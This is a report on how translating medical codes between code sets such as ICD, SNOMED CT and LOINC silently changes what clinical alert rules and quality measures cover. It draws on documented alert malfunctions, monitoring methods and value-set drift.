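# Loss of meaning when automated decisions pass through mismatched code sets

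## Code sets, value sets and crosswalks

Hospitals, insurers and government agencies record many facts, such as diagnoses and drugs, as codes from predefined lists. Software applies rules to these codes to raise alerts, pick patients for studies and decide which claims an insurer pays. The lists differ between institutions and change over time, so institutions translate codes from one list to another. After a translation, a rule can cover different cases from the ones its writer intended. Usually no error message appears, because every code in the translated record is valid. Most measurements of this problem come from medicine.

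In a hypothetical hospital, the diagnosis list has one code for coma in type 1 diabetes and another for coma in type 2 diabetes. A rule in the hospital's software books every patient with the type 1 code into a course on insulin pumps, which the hospital offers only to people with type 1 diabetes. The rule works until the hospital moves its records into a new database, whose list has a single code for diabetic coma. A technician updates the rule to look for that code, and a week later the software books a man with type 2 diabetes into the course. His doctor had entered the right diagnosis, the translation table had supplied the nearest available code, and the software had run the rule as written, but the new code didn't distinguish between the two types of diabetes, as the rule required.

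This report uses "specification loss", which is not a standard term, to mean a change in which cases a rule covers, caused by translating its codes or its data. Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, write of "information loss". Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in transformation*, use "semantic drift" to mean that a diagnosis no longer corresponds to its representation in a research list. Both of their terms describe what happens to codes rather than to rules, and a code can lose detail without harming a particular rule.

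### The lists and the tables between them

A code set is a managed list of codes, each with a stated meaning, from which anyone filling in a record must choose. US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, define a code set to include the descriptions as well as the codes. Technical documents often use the term "code system" instead.

A value set is the list of codes that a rule, query or measure counts as one concept. A measure of heart treatment might need one for "beta-blocker", because a drug list has separate codes for individual beta-blockers. *Value Set Guidance*, from the eCQI Resource Center, a US government site on electronic quality measures, describes value sets as lists of codes and terms that define clinical concepts. Some research networks call them concept sets. An author can list the codes one by one or give a formula, such as "all the codes below insulin-dependent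 diabetes in the hierarchy", that a computer uses to generate the list. CMS's *Codes, Code Systems, and Value Sets* (2021), guidance from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, favors the formula for many value sets.

A crosswalk is a table that maps each code in one code set to the corresponding code or codes in another. HL7's *Resource ConceptMap* specifies how to write crosswalks in FHIR, the main current standard for exchanging health records. Under that specification, a crosswalk maps codes in one direction only. The reverse mapping is often valid, but users cannot assume that it is.

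A crosswalk is also made for a particular purpose. HL7's *Terminology Maps* quotes the international standard's definition of mapping, which ends with "for a given purpose". Someone translating clinical diagnoses into ICD, the International Classification of Diseases, to compile statistics may need only a broad category, but an insurer may accept only the most detailed codes. The same diagnosis can then have several possible targets, and choosing among them requires information that the diagnosis code does not contain. Sleep apnea has a single code in the clinical code set SNOMED CT, but ICD-10 has one code for newborns and another for other patients, so the translator needs to know the patient's age.

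ICD, SNOMED CT and phecodes divide the same facts differently because people built them for different purposes. ICD gives each disorder a single code, which CMS describes as useful for billing. In ICD-9, an infection of an organ had to be classified under either infections or the organ. SNOMED CT allows both, and by CMS's count in 2021 it had more than 357,000 concepts, so a doctor can be far more specific. Code sets for research are often less specific. Phecodes, for example, group ICD codes into broad disease categories, which researchers use to search large collections of records for links between genes and disease.

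In *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimino remarked that a general practitioner might not want to choose among fine-grained diabetes codes, while an endocrinologist might insist on them. Cimino proposed a single vocabulary with several levels of detail, but institutions have mostly kept separate lists and translated between them.

### How a translation changes meaning

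The simplest change is a merger, or many-to-one mapping, in which several source codes (the codes that someone originally entered) become one target code. For example, ICD-9 has separate codes for one kind of diabetic coma in type 1 and type 2 patients. In the crosswalk that Hripcsak and colleagues studied, both become the SNOMED CT code "Coma associated with diabetes mellitus", so nobody can tell the two groups apart from that code alone.

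Many code mergers do no harm. MIMIC, a database of hospital records, had six codes for body temperature, some for Celsius and some for Fahrenheit. *Transformation and Evaluation of the MIMIC Database* mapped all six to one code and converted the numbers to match. If the codes had been merged without converting the numbers, a reading of 100 would have become ambiguous.

Nestor and colleagues measured merging among 585 kidney-related ICD codes in use at a New York health system. The crosswalk to Phecodes covered 558 of them and grouped them into 87 categories, with a median of three codes per category and a maximum of 51. Three kidney specialists, working from the labels alone, rated 39% of these matches as poor. They rated none of the SNOMED CT matches as poor, though that crosswalk covered only 35% of the codes. Merging does not explain all of the poor matches. The specialists also gave a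 poor rating to 60% of the matches for the 20 codes that were the only kidney code in their Phecode, possibly because the category was broader than the diagnosis. The statistical link between heavier merging and worse ratings also became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for how similar the codes within a category were.

A single code can also split into several. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), a large research network, creates two database records when one source code needs two target codes, a convention set out in *What to do when a source codes maps to two standard concepts*. This preserves the content but makes it harder to see that its parts belong together. In *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program*, ICD-9 code V37.0, for certain multiple births in which some siblings were born alive and others were stillborn, becomes three SNOMED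 CT codes, for multiple birth, live birth and stillbirth. According to the paper, a search for live births may then return false positives. Hripcsak and colleagues consider splits fairly easy to handle because a query can require all the parts together. This works as long as the software can still identify which parts came from the same original entry.

Sometimes a code has no equivalent in the target list. The National Library of Medicine, which publishes a crosswalk from ICD-9 to SNOMED CT, gives several reasons. Some codes are catch-alls, such as pneumonia due to a virus "not elsewhere classified". Others combine several findings, such as a swelling, mass or lump in the head and neck. In other cases the two lists differ in detail. The usual fallback is a broader code. *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage* reports an extreme case, in which the ICD-10 code for evaluating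 a patient with chronic liver disease before a transplant is mapped to "patient encounter status". A rule that looked for transplant candidates could not identify them from that code, and the paper found no comparable SNOMED CT code to replace it.

*Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* (Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues, 2026) reports precision labels for 142,113 of OHDSI's mappings, of which 83% are exact and 17% lose detail. These are percentages of mappings, not patients, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. A source code may also have no mapping at all. When the MIMIC team converted its data to OMOP, OHDSI's common database format, 62% of the 24.9 million drug records ended up without a standard code, so a rule that uses only standard codes would miss them.

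Cimino argued that the meaning of a code, once created, must never change, even if the code falls out of use. For example, maintainers must not rename the old diagnosis "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", because some of the patients who received it in 1980 may have had something else. A rule that looks for a code will find nothing if maintainers have moved its meaning to a new code, and will find the wrong records if they have given the old code a new meaning. *The Necessity of Interoperability to Uncover the Full Potential of Digital Health* reports such a change of meaning in LOINC, a code set for laboratory tests and other observations. Between two releases, code 18682-5 changed from an ambulance claim attachment to an emergency medicine note.

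A catch-all code can change meaning while its number and name stay the same. Each time the maintainers add a specific code for something that used to fall under "not elsewhere classified", the catch-all covers less. Cimino called this "semantic drift", a narrower use of the phrase than Nestor's.

The membership of a value set can change even if nobody edits it. If its author defined it by a formula over a hierarchy, its members depend on the version of the code set, as the eCQI Resource Center explains in its guidance to authors. A handwritten list can become outdated because it stays fixed when the code set changes. Either kind will miss patients whose old records contain retired codes if it includes only current ones. Dymshyts (2024) checked 599 definitions in OHDSI's shared library for selecting patients and found that changes between vocabulary releases had affected 343 of them. In total,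 the definitions gained 2,665 source codes and lost 854. Many of the changes improved the crosswalks, so a changed definition is not necessarily worse, but it may select different patients than it did a year earlier.

### Translating the data and translating the rule

An institution can translate its records, its rules or both. Ostropolets and colleagues report that some research networks leave each hospital's codes as they are and reconcile the differences during analysis, which means rewriting the rule for each code set. OHDSI instead converts American ICD-10 codes, British Read codes and the Korean version of ICD to SNOMED CT before analysis, so one rule works for every database. Its OMOP data model keeps the source code alongside the translated one, so an analyst who suspects that meaning was lost can check the original.

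A rule written in ICD-9 codes still has to be translated after the data are converted, because it matches nothing in a column of SNOMED CT codes. Hripcsak and colleagues treat this as a separate task and point out that OHDSI designed its crosswalks for records. Converting a record requires the best available target for each code, but translating a rule requires a set of targets that together select the right cases and leave out the others. Converting the rule's codes one by one with the crosswalk does not guarantee such a set.

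The problem is harder when an institution stops using the old list altogether. New records have no code from that list, so nobody can count the rule's errors by comparing old and new codes. Someone has to decide instead what the rule's author would have wanted.

### When a rule survives translation

Where the source codes do still exist, there is an exact test. Let f be the crosswalk, so that f(a) is the target code for source code a, and let S be the set of source codes that the rule covers. Then f(S) is the set of target codes that the members of S turn into, and f⁻¹(f(S)) is the set of all source codes that turn into any of those targets. This last set always contains S. It may also contain codes from outside S that share a target with a code inside it. The rule survives only if there are no such codes:

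S = f⁻¹(f(S))

A rule applied to translated data must accept or reject each target code as a whole. If a target code mixes in-scope and out-of-scope source codes, accepting it includes out-of-scope cases, and rejecting it excludes in-scope ones. Hripcsak and colleagues write that when a definition includes one of the merged codes and excludes another, there is "no way in the mapped data to get them all right". If no target code is mixed, a rule that accepts exactly f(S) covers exactly the original cases. In the invented hospital, S contains only the type 1 code, while f⁻¹(f(S)) contains the type 1 and type 2 codes, so the rule fails the test.

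Counting records gives the size of the unavoidable error. For each target code b, let in(b) be the number of records with that code whose source code the rule covers, and out(b) the number whose source code it does not cover. Accepting b adds out(b) errors and rejecting it adds in(b). The decision about one target code does not affect any other, so the least possible total is the sum of the smaller counts:

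E = Σ min(in(b), out(b)), summed over all target codes b

Suppose the hospital has 900 records of type 1 coma and 100 of type 2 coma, all now under the shared code. A rule meant to find the type 1 records makes 100 errors if it includes that code and 900 if it excludes it, so rewriting the rule cannot bring the errors below 100. If the numbers were reversed, the best rule would exclude the code and miss all 100 type 1 records.

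Suppose the hospital instead had a rule that sends every patient with a diabetic coma to a follow-up clinic. All 1,000 records are then in scope, so the least error is zero. The crosswalk and the records haven't changed, so the loss must depend on the rule as well as the crosswalk. A hospital therefore cannot predict which of its rules will fail from a score that describes the crosswalk alone, such as its entropy. Hripcsak and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Their definition of type 1 diabetes involved eight SNOMED CT codes that each combined several source codes, and only one of the eight caused any patients to be misclassified.

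In the same study, researchers faced this choice with a definition of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that included ICD-9 code 314.0 but excluded the narrower code 314.00. Both become a single SNOMED CT code. Insurers do not reimburse 314.0, so the researchers expected few patients to have it and rejected the shared code. On ICD-9 data, their version missed 19 of 14,399 patients and wrongly added none. An automatic translation, which accepted every SNOMED CT code that the original codes turned into, missed nobody and wrongly added 1,362. This kind of translation can only err by including too much, because it accepts every mixed code without comparing the counts.

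The formula assumes that each record has one code, that each source code has one target and that the two kinds of error count equally. The first assumption often fails in real data. A patient may have several related codes, and if one loses its meaning, another can keep the patient in the right group, so there may be fewer misclassified patients than misclassified records. The second assumption fails when one source code maps to several targets, though the test still works if the software treats the whole combination of targets as a single code. A rule that also uses prescriptions or free text may make fewer errors than the formula's minimum, because it has other ways to separate the cases.

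When one error is worse than the other, the hospital can multiply each count by a weight for that error before choosing the smaller total, and this can reverse the decision. If wrongly enrolling a patient in the pump course is ten times as bad as missing one, including the shared code scores 1,000 (100 wrong enrollments times ten) and excluding it scores 900 (900 missed patients times one). The hospital does better to exclude the code, even though nine in ten of the records under it are type 1.

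## Hospital alerts that failed when a code changed, 2009–2019

An alert rule can fail even when a change of codes loses no information. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a heart drug received a new code with the same meaning as the old one, but nobody updated an alert rule to accept both codes, and the mistake went unnoticed for more than three years. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed this failure and three others at the hospital from alert logs, rule logic, program code and interviews with staff.

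### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heart rhythms. It often makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes overactive, so the hospital wanted every patient on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). Its outpatient record system, which it had built itself, reminded doctors to order the test if a patient had been on amiodarone for at least a year and the record contained no TSH result from the past year. The software identified amiodarone by its internal drug code, 40.

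In November 2009, the code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 in another system, but the alert still checked for 40. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. Patients who started later had the new code, but they would not have qualified for a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year, so the mistake had no visible effect at first. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as some of the earlier patients stopped taking amiodarone and new patients started.

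One of the researchers discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the record system for a comparison of vendors' products. The researcher picked the amiodarone alert as an example, but it failed to appear for several test patients who had been on the drug for more than a year and had never had a TSH test. Staff fixed the rule the next day by making it accept both the old code, 40, and the new one, 7099. Replacing 40 with 7099 would have made the alert work for the new patients but stopped it working for the old ones.

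The researchers estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the failure, allowing for long-term growth in alerts and for quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the failure, but only 23,519 fired, a deficit of 9,774, or 29%. The deficit measures missing alerts rather than affected patients or missed tests, because the same alert can fire many times for one person and a doctor may order a test without a reminder.

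### When an unrecognized drug causes too many alerts

Another alert at the same hospital recommended antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one and had no medical reason to avoid them. The rule used drug classes instead of a list of individual drugs so that it would be easier to maintain. The software used a separate classification service to look up which drugs belonged to the antiplatelet classes. In 2012, after someone restarted the server that hosted this service, a database fault caused it to return no drugs for those classes.

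The rule and the patients' records were intact, but the value set had become empty, so the software treated every patient with coronary artery disease as if they were taking no antiplatelet drug. Over 19 days the alert fired 94,343 times, against 24,751 expected, an excess of 69,592, or about 3,700 a day. Users began to complain almost immediately, although the teams responsible took several weeks to find and fix the cause. The amiodarone deficit, by contrast, averaged about eight alerts a day over the 39 months from the code change to its discovery.

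In both cases the software failed to recognize a drug that a patient was taking. The effects were opposite because the drug played a different part in each rule. Leaving out some details, the rules were:

Amiodarone alert = on amiodarone AND NOT recently tested

Antiplatelet alert = has coronary artery disease AND NOT on an antiplatelet drug

When a code is missing from a value set, the software can treat a true condition as false. The alert then fails to appear if the rule requires that condition, or appears for patients who do not need it if the condition comes after "NOT". A rule with both kinds of condition can fail either way. If the laboratory had changed its code for the TSH test, the amiodarone alert would have kept appearing for patients who had already had the test.

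*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, describes both patterns in a collection of 68 failures from 14 US clinical sites. Pharmacies and laboratories often control their own code lists, and a change to either can break a rule that someone else maintains. Adding a code can also break a rule, even when the new code doesn't replace an old one. When one medical center added a new brand of the drug carbamazepine to its drug list, nobody added the brand to the alert for monitoring patients on the drug, so doctors treating patients with that brand received no reminders. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, by Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), likewise reports missing and unwanted alerts among nine failures related to how patients take a drug, such as by mouth or as eye drops.

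### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

The other two failures at Brigham did not involve code sets, but they help to separate the effect of a code change from the effect of a reminder going silent. In one, someone added conditions on sex and smoking status to a reminder about lead tests for two-year-olds, apparently by accident, and left the required values blank. The software treated the blank conditions as false, so the reminder stopped. In the other, a software upgrade meant to tidy up the program made many reminders fire wrongly. A healthy two-month-old boy's record filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests.

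The upgrade problem drew immediate complaints, and staff fixed it within a few days. The lead reminder malfunctioned for 850 days, and by the model's estimate, 176,708 alerts were missing over that period. The two failures that suppressed alerts lasted for years, while the two that produced extra alerts lasted for days or weeks. Four cases from one hospital are too few to establish a rule, but the difference has a plausible explanation.

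Doctors can report an unwanted alert, but when no alert appears, they usually cannot tell whether the patient does not need one or the software has failed. To find out, they would have to remember the rule and check the patient's history against it, which is the work the alert was supposed to save them. Wright and colleagues compare the problem to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the important clue is a dog that did not bark. The amiodarone failure was especially hard to notice because doctors still saw the alert for patients with the old code.

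Complaints did not always reach the people who could act on them. Wright and colleagues found that users at Brigham often knew about malfunctions that software developers and safety leaders were mostly unaware of. Poor records made the investigation harder. The database where staff were supposed to record every rule change had no entry for the edit to the lead reminder, and a fault in the automatic log kept the researchers from reconstructing the sequence of edits. They had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had been.

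### How common the failures are

The Brigham researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee the use of clinical software, through a mailing list to see whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who responded, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction of their alerts or other decision support, and 11 reported four or more a year. Eighteen said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed to malfunctions, 18 cited upgrades of the record system, and 12 cited rules that had been inadvertently switched on or off.

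The sample was not representative, and officers who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to respond. The survey also grouped codes and data fields in one answer and did not ask how many malfunctions each cause had led to. The results suggest that Brigham was not unusual in having this kind of problem, but they cannot show what share of malfunctions comes from changed codes.

Of the 29 sites, 24 had found malfunctions through users' reports, nine through continuing tests of the software, and six through reviews of alert performance. The officers therefore probably knew more about unwanted alerts than missing ones. The collection of 68 failures has a similar limitation, because many of its cases came from interviews and surveys about failures that staff had already discovered. In that collection, new codes and terms were the third most common cause, after mistakes in building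 rules and mistakes in designing them.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues avoided some of this bias in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017) by searching for unreported failures. They examined the monthly history of 226 alerts over five years at Oregon Health & Science University, which used a record system from the vendor Epic. One researcher looked at a chart of each alert and picked out 21 that seemed to behave oddly. After checking records and talking to staff, the team confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had previously identified.

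| Purpose of the alert | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make doctors use a standard form to order enoxaparin, a blood thinner | The alert recognized only a placeholder code for the drug, and list maintenance gave doctors access to the real code | Alerts fell from roughly 60–100 a month to fewer than 10 |
| Prevent patients from leaving without a flu vaccine that a doctor had ordered | Staff forgot to switch the alert on for two flu seasons | No seasonal alerts in 2011–12 and 2014–15 |
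| Make sure that blood cancer patients had a recent height measurement | The hospital discontinued the department entry on which the alert depended | Alerts stopped after March 2014 |
| Recommend antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | Someone edited the drug classes that suppress the alert | Alerts at least doubled in October 2010 |

The enoxaparin and height alerts failed in much the same way as the amiodarone alert, because each depended on an identifier that the hospital had replaced or retired. The enoxaparin alert still fired occasionally because some doctors had saved the placeholder in their personal drug lists. Such an identifier need not describe anything medical. The height alert depended on a "department," which in the hospital's software is mainly an entry for scheduling and billing, and staff can discontinue one with almost no visible change in the clinic.

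The antiplatelet failure is harder to interpret. The edit added anticoagulants to the drugs that suppress the alert, so the number of alerts should have fallen. It rose instead, and neither the researchers nor the pharmacy staff involved could explain why. The number later dropped to slightly below its old level, also for no known reason.

Of the other 17 alerts with unusual-looking charts, eight had changed for legitimate reasons and nine remained unexplained. Kassakian and colleagues estimated that a hospital with more than 200 alerts would find one or two malfunctions a year. If all nine unexplained alerts were malfunctions, the rate in their data would be nearly four a year for 200 alerts. Even that could be too low, since the researchers investigated only alerts whose charts looked unusual.

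### Looking for changes in the number of alerts

Charts like these are the simplest way to find a failure that nobody has reported. After discovering the amiodarone failure, the Brigham team plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and found that the lead-screening alert had also failed. A person reading the charts can allow for known events, such as a flu season, and spot an alert that has suddenly stopped. But reviewing hundreds of charts takes time, and slow changes are much harder to see than sudden ones.

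A control chart automates part of the work. It uses an alert's past counts to calculate a range of normal variation and flags counts that fall outside it. For an alert with an average of m firings a month, the usual limits are:

m ± 3√m

The square root of m is the standard deviation expected if the firings are independent and happen at a constant average rate. An alert that averages 100 firings a month would have limits of 70 and 130. Kassakian and colleagues also used three tests for less extreme patterns, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average or six rises or falls in a row.

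The team could apply control charts to 154 of the 226 alerts. The others lacked a sufficiently stable history, and a seasonal alert such as the flu reminder did not fit the method. Among the 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 alerts that the researcher had picked out by eye, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 others, so only 29% of the flagged alerts matched the researcher's choices. These percentages measure agreement with the researcher's visual judgment, not how well the method finds malfunctions. The team had confirmed only three of the 62 flagged alerts as malfunctions, but it had not investigated the 44 that looked normal to the researcher.

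A slow decline might eventually trigger the test for eight successive counts on the same side of the average, but by then an analyst would have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as doctors prescribing less of the drug. Control charts are also unsuitable for an alert that has been wrong since its first day, because its past counts may be stable and would look normal on the chart.

Statistical models can allow for more complicated patterns. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six models on four alerts they knew had malfunctioned. Some models identify a date when the average number of alerts changes, and others identify counts that differ from what the earlier pattern predicts. Five models detected the failures of the lead alert and a pneumococcal vaccination alert. The sixth, E-Divisive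 with Median, detected the amiodarone problem.

The best choice of model therefore seems to depend on the kind of failure, which a hospital does not know in advance. Four known failures are also too few to show how a model would perform across hundreds of alerts. Changes are also easier to find in old records than to notice as they happen. The amiodarone alert declined slowly, then jumped suddenly in February 2013 when staff repaired the rule, and a model that detected the jump would not have helped the hospital in 2011.

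Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, designed a method for detecting changes as they happen. Each day, it removes the usual weekly pattern from an alert's counts and examines the latest 14 days. For each possible date c in that window, it compares two explanations of the counts, one in which the average changed on date c and one in which it stayed the same:

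r(c) = log L(change on date c) − log L(no change)

Here L is the likelihood of the observed counts under the best-fitting version of each explanation. The day's score is the largest value of r(c), and a high score suggests that something has changed. The hospital chooses the threshold score for starting an investigation. A lower threshold finds changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

The researchers tested the method on 14 rules from a large teaching hospital, which had 22 known changes in total. Overall, it detected the changes sooner than the existing methods did at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers then artificially raised or lowered the alert counts for four rules with no known changes. The method worked well when the number of alerts doubled or halved. When the number rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth, no method did much better than random scores, and some did worse.

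This kind of monitoring would probably have missed the amiodarone failure. By a rough calculation, if the alert had declined steadily to nothing over the 27 months between the end of the first year and its repair, the number of alerts would have fallen by less than 2% of its original level in each 14-day window. The actual loss was smaller, and the method had difficulty detecting even a sudden fall of 17%. A longer window would make a slow decline easier to see but would delay the discovery of sudden failures.

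### Reading clinicians' complaints

Some record systems let doctors type a reason when they dismiss an alert. These comments can reveal a rule that has been wrong since it was switched on, even if the number of alerts never changes. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied such comments at Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that included Brigham, after a student noticed how angry some were.

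Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert there, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. For each of the 120, a researcher read up to 50 comments and checked the complaints against patients' records and the rule's logic. The team classified 62 rules as broken and another 13 as working but in need of improvement, together 27% of the 282 rules.

That share is much higher than the one Kassakian and colleagues found, partly because the definitions differ. Aaron and colleagues called a rule broken if it had fired even once in a way that contradicted its stated logic, so some of the 62 may have worked most of the time. Not all of the problems involved codes. One alert warned about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered text such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Correcting that mistake cut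 the alerts from 977 to 474 a week.

Some comments pointed almost directly to the faulty value set. One alert recommended beta-blockers for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug list put carvedilol in a separate class, "alpha/beta blockers," that the rule did not include. "He is on beta blocker!" one doctor wrote. A chart of alert counts might have shown nothing unusual, since the rule could be wrong without any code changing.

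The researchers also tested three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first. They scored each by AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks malfunctioning rules above working ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking rules by how often doctors commented scored 0.487, slightly worse than chance. Ranking them by words and punctuation that suggested frustration scored 0.723, and 16 of the top 20 rules had malfunctions, compared with about 12 in a random order. A statistical classifier trained on labeled comments scored 0.738, with malfunctions in 17 of its top 20. Because the comments averaged only 25 characters, the hospital group decided its staff could read all of them every day, with the angry ones highlighted.

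Reviewing doctors' comments on dismissed alerts cannot detect an alert that fails to appear, because doctors have nothing to dismiss. Even the doctors who still saw the amiodarone alert would probably have made no useful complaints, since it was correct whenever it fired. The method also depends on doctors choosing to comment. The team did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so its count of malfunctions is a minimum.

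More recent work at Mayo Clinic has a similar limitation. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians' work, using data from the first half of 2023. They ranked the alerts by how often clinicians overrode them and looked for sharp changes over time. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of the overrides. Three of these had risen sharply, including a warning that a patient was not under the right infection precautions. Technical staff found no error in that alert's logic and no recent change to the software, but the increase came around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19.

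The researchers got that explanation by interviewing people who knew the clinical work, and could not have got it from a chart alone. Their screening works well for finding alerts that waste clinicians' time. But an alert that has stopped firing produces no overrides, so it would not reach the top of their list.

### Checking the codes themselves

To catch failures like the amiodarone one, a hospital could monitor codes as well as alerts. New prescriptions under code 40 should have stopped as soon as code 7099 replaced it in November 2009. A check for codes that rules still require but staff no longer enter could have found the mismatch a year before the first patient missed a reminder. Wright and colleagues recommended tools that show which rules a proposed code change would affect. By the time of the comments study, Partners HealthCare was monitoring changes to the codes in its rules.

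Such checks need an accurate record of which rules depend on which codes. The Oregon hospital had a system to warn analysts when a change in one part of the software might affect another, but staff had to maintain its list of connections by hand. Kassakian and colleagues considered it impractical to retest every alert after every change, because staff changed the system so often. Checking for retired codes would not have found the carvedilol error, because the drug's class was still in use and had never been part of the rule.

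## Value sets that drifted from their purpose, 2011–2026

A value set can consist entirely of current codes and still select the wrong patients. Its author chose codes that matched a concept, such as "drugs that help people stop smoking", but both the code set and medicine keep changing. Value-set drift is the growing gap between the codes and the intended concept.

### Fixed lists and rules

Technical documents call a value set extensional if it is a fixed list and intensional if it is a rule that a computer re-evaluates whenever the code set changes. For example, a rule for personality disorders might include the SNOMED CT code "Personality disorder" and everything below it in the hierarchy, but leave out "Organic personality disorder" and everything below that. In version v of SNOMED CT, the value set would be:

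V(v) = D(personality disorder, v) − D(organic personality disorder, v)

Here D(c, v) is code c and all the codes below it in version v, and the minus sign removes the unwanted ones. If the maintainers add a new type of personality disorder, the rule includes its code automatically, while a fixed list misses it until someone adds it. But a rule can also include codes its author never saw and wouldn't want. The maintainers may put a code in the wrong part of the hierarchy, or in a place that makes medical sense but doesn't suit the author's purpose.

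*SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes* (Chu, Kannan and colleagues, 2019) compared official fixed code lists for 10 conditions in US quality measures with rules for the same conditions at a Texas medical center. The lists contained a median of 35% of the SNOMED CT codes that the rules produced. Doctors at the center pick diagnoses from a menu of clinical terms linked to those codes, and the lists covered a median of 65% of the terms. The list for bipolar disorder had 99 codes and the rule produced 109, but the list for hypertension had only 12 codes and the rule produced 233.

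The researchers calculated these percentages by treating the rules as correct, though they sometimes had to infer what a list's author had intended. For pregnancy, the official list had 35 codes. The researchers' rule produced 156 codes if it left out complications of pregnancy and 1,262 if it included them, and either choice could be right for some purpose. The percentages also don't measure drift alone, since an author may have left codes out at the start. The study's more practical argument for rules is that they are easier to check. The rules took a median of three codes to write, while fixed lists with the same contents needed 78.

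The eCQI Resource Center's *Value set development* explains that the "Latest" copy of a value set in the Value Set Authority Center, the US government's repository, can change when either the definition or the code set does. For official quality measures, CMS specifies the code-set versions for each yearly release, so everyone using that release gets the same list.

When a measure needs retired codes because it looks back over several years, the eCQI Resource Center tells measure authors to include those codes explicitly and document why. British drug codes can change when a supplier changes its name, so researchers working with UK Biobank, a large British health study, needed old codes to identify prescriptions. In *Harmonizing UK primary care prescription records for research*, they combined every release of the National Health Service's drug dictionary from 2014 to 2024 and linked each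 old code to its latest replacement.

### Invalid codes in US quality measures

In December 2011, the National Quality Forum, a US organization that endorses measures of health care, published 113 measures that used 1,463 different value sets. Researchers at the National Library of Medicine checked whether the 163,788 codes in these value sets were correctly formed, existed in the relevant code set and were still current. They found that 5% of the codes were invalid. These codes appeared in 19% of the value sets, and 79% of the measures had at least one faulty value set.

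The percentage rises because a measure depends on many value sets, about 13 on average even if no two measures shared any. If each value set had a 19% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that a measure with 13 of them had at least one fault would be:

1 − (1 − 0.19)¹³ ≈ 0.94

The actual share was lower, perhaps because the faults were concentrated in certain measures.

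An invalid code usually matches no records, so a measure may miss patients unless another code on the list matches their records. The audit did not estimate how many patients the measures missed. It also could not detect a valid code on the wrong list, such as a code for eye drops on a list of heart drugs.

Some of the errors were not caused by drift. In April 2012, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) assembled a group to improve the measures. ONC's slide deck *Quality Measure Essential Components Tiger Team* (2012) lists typing mistakes, codes labeled with the wrong code set, and codes missing their final zeros. A spreadsheet can drop those zeros by reading the ICD-9 code 314.00 as a number and storing it as 314, a broader category. The slides also list "stale codes", a form of drift, and attribute them to the lack of any system for updating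 value sets.

The group planned a central repository and routine checks that each code existed and matched its description. By 2013 the Value Set Authority Center offered a tool for writing value sets, though according to Chu and colleagues the tool at first supported only fixed lists.

### How an update changes a score

A quality measure is usually a fraction. The denominator counts the patients who should receive a particular kind of care, and the numerator counts those who received it. Value sets help determine who belongs in each group, so updating one can change a clinic's score even if its doctors do nothing differently.

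Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients whose records contain a code on the diabetes list, and 700 of them had an eye exam, for a score of 70%. An update adds codes that bring in another 280 patients, of whom 140 had the exam. The score falls to 840 out of 1,280, or about 66%. The new score may be more accurate, since the added patients had diabetes all along, but comparing it with last year's would make it look as if the clinic's care had worsened.

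Cholan, Weiskopf and colleagues (2018), in *Specifications of Clinical Quality Measures and Value Set Vocabularies Shift Over Time*, compared the 2015, 2016 and 2017 versions of four official measures by running them in a registry that calculates scores. Performance rates changed by up to 5.32% between versions, and the number of patients counted as having key conditions rose by up to 28%. These are the largest changes among four measures, so they may not be typical. The updates also revised the measures' logic, so changes to the value sets did not cause all of the difference.

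### When a listed drug gets a new use

The official measures changed because their maintainers revised them. A value set can also change because a company has started selling a new product. Varenicline is a drug that helps people stop smoking, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for that purpose in 2006. One health care organization had an alert for smokers who were not receiving any drug of this kind:

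Alert = smokes AND NOT on a smoking-cessation drug

The value set for smoking-cessation drugs listed active ingredients, including varenicline, but not how patients took them. In 2021 the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the organization's drug database, the software automatically added it to the value set. The alert for smokers who were receiving no help with quitting then failed to appear for those who used the spray for their eyes. One of the researchers in the medication-route study by Wright and colleagues discovered the mistake after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checking his organization's value sets. The study does not estimate how many patients the mistake affected.

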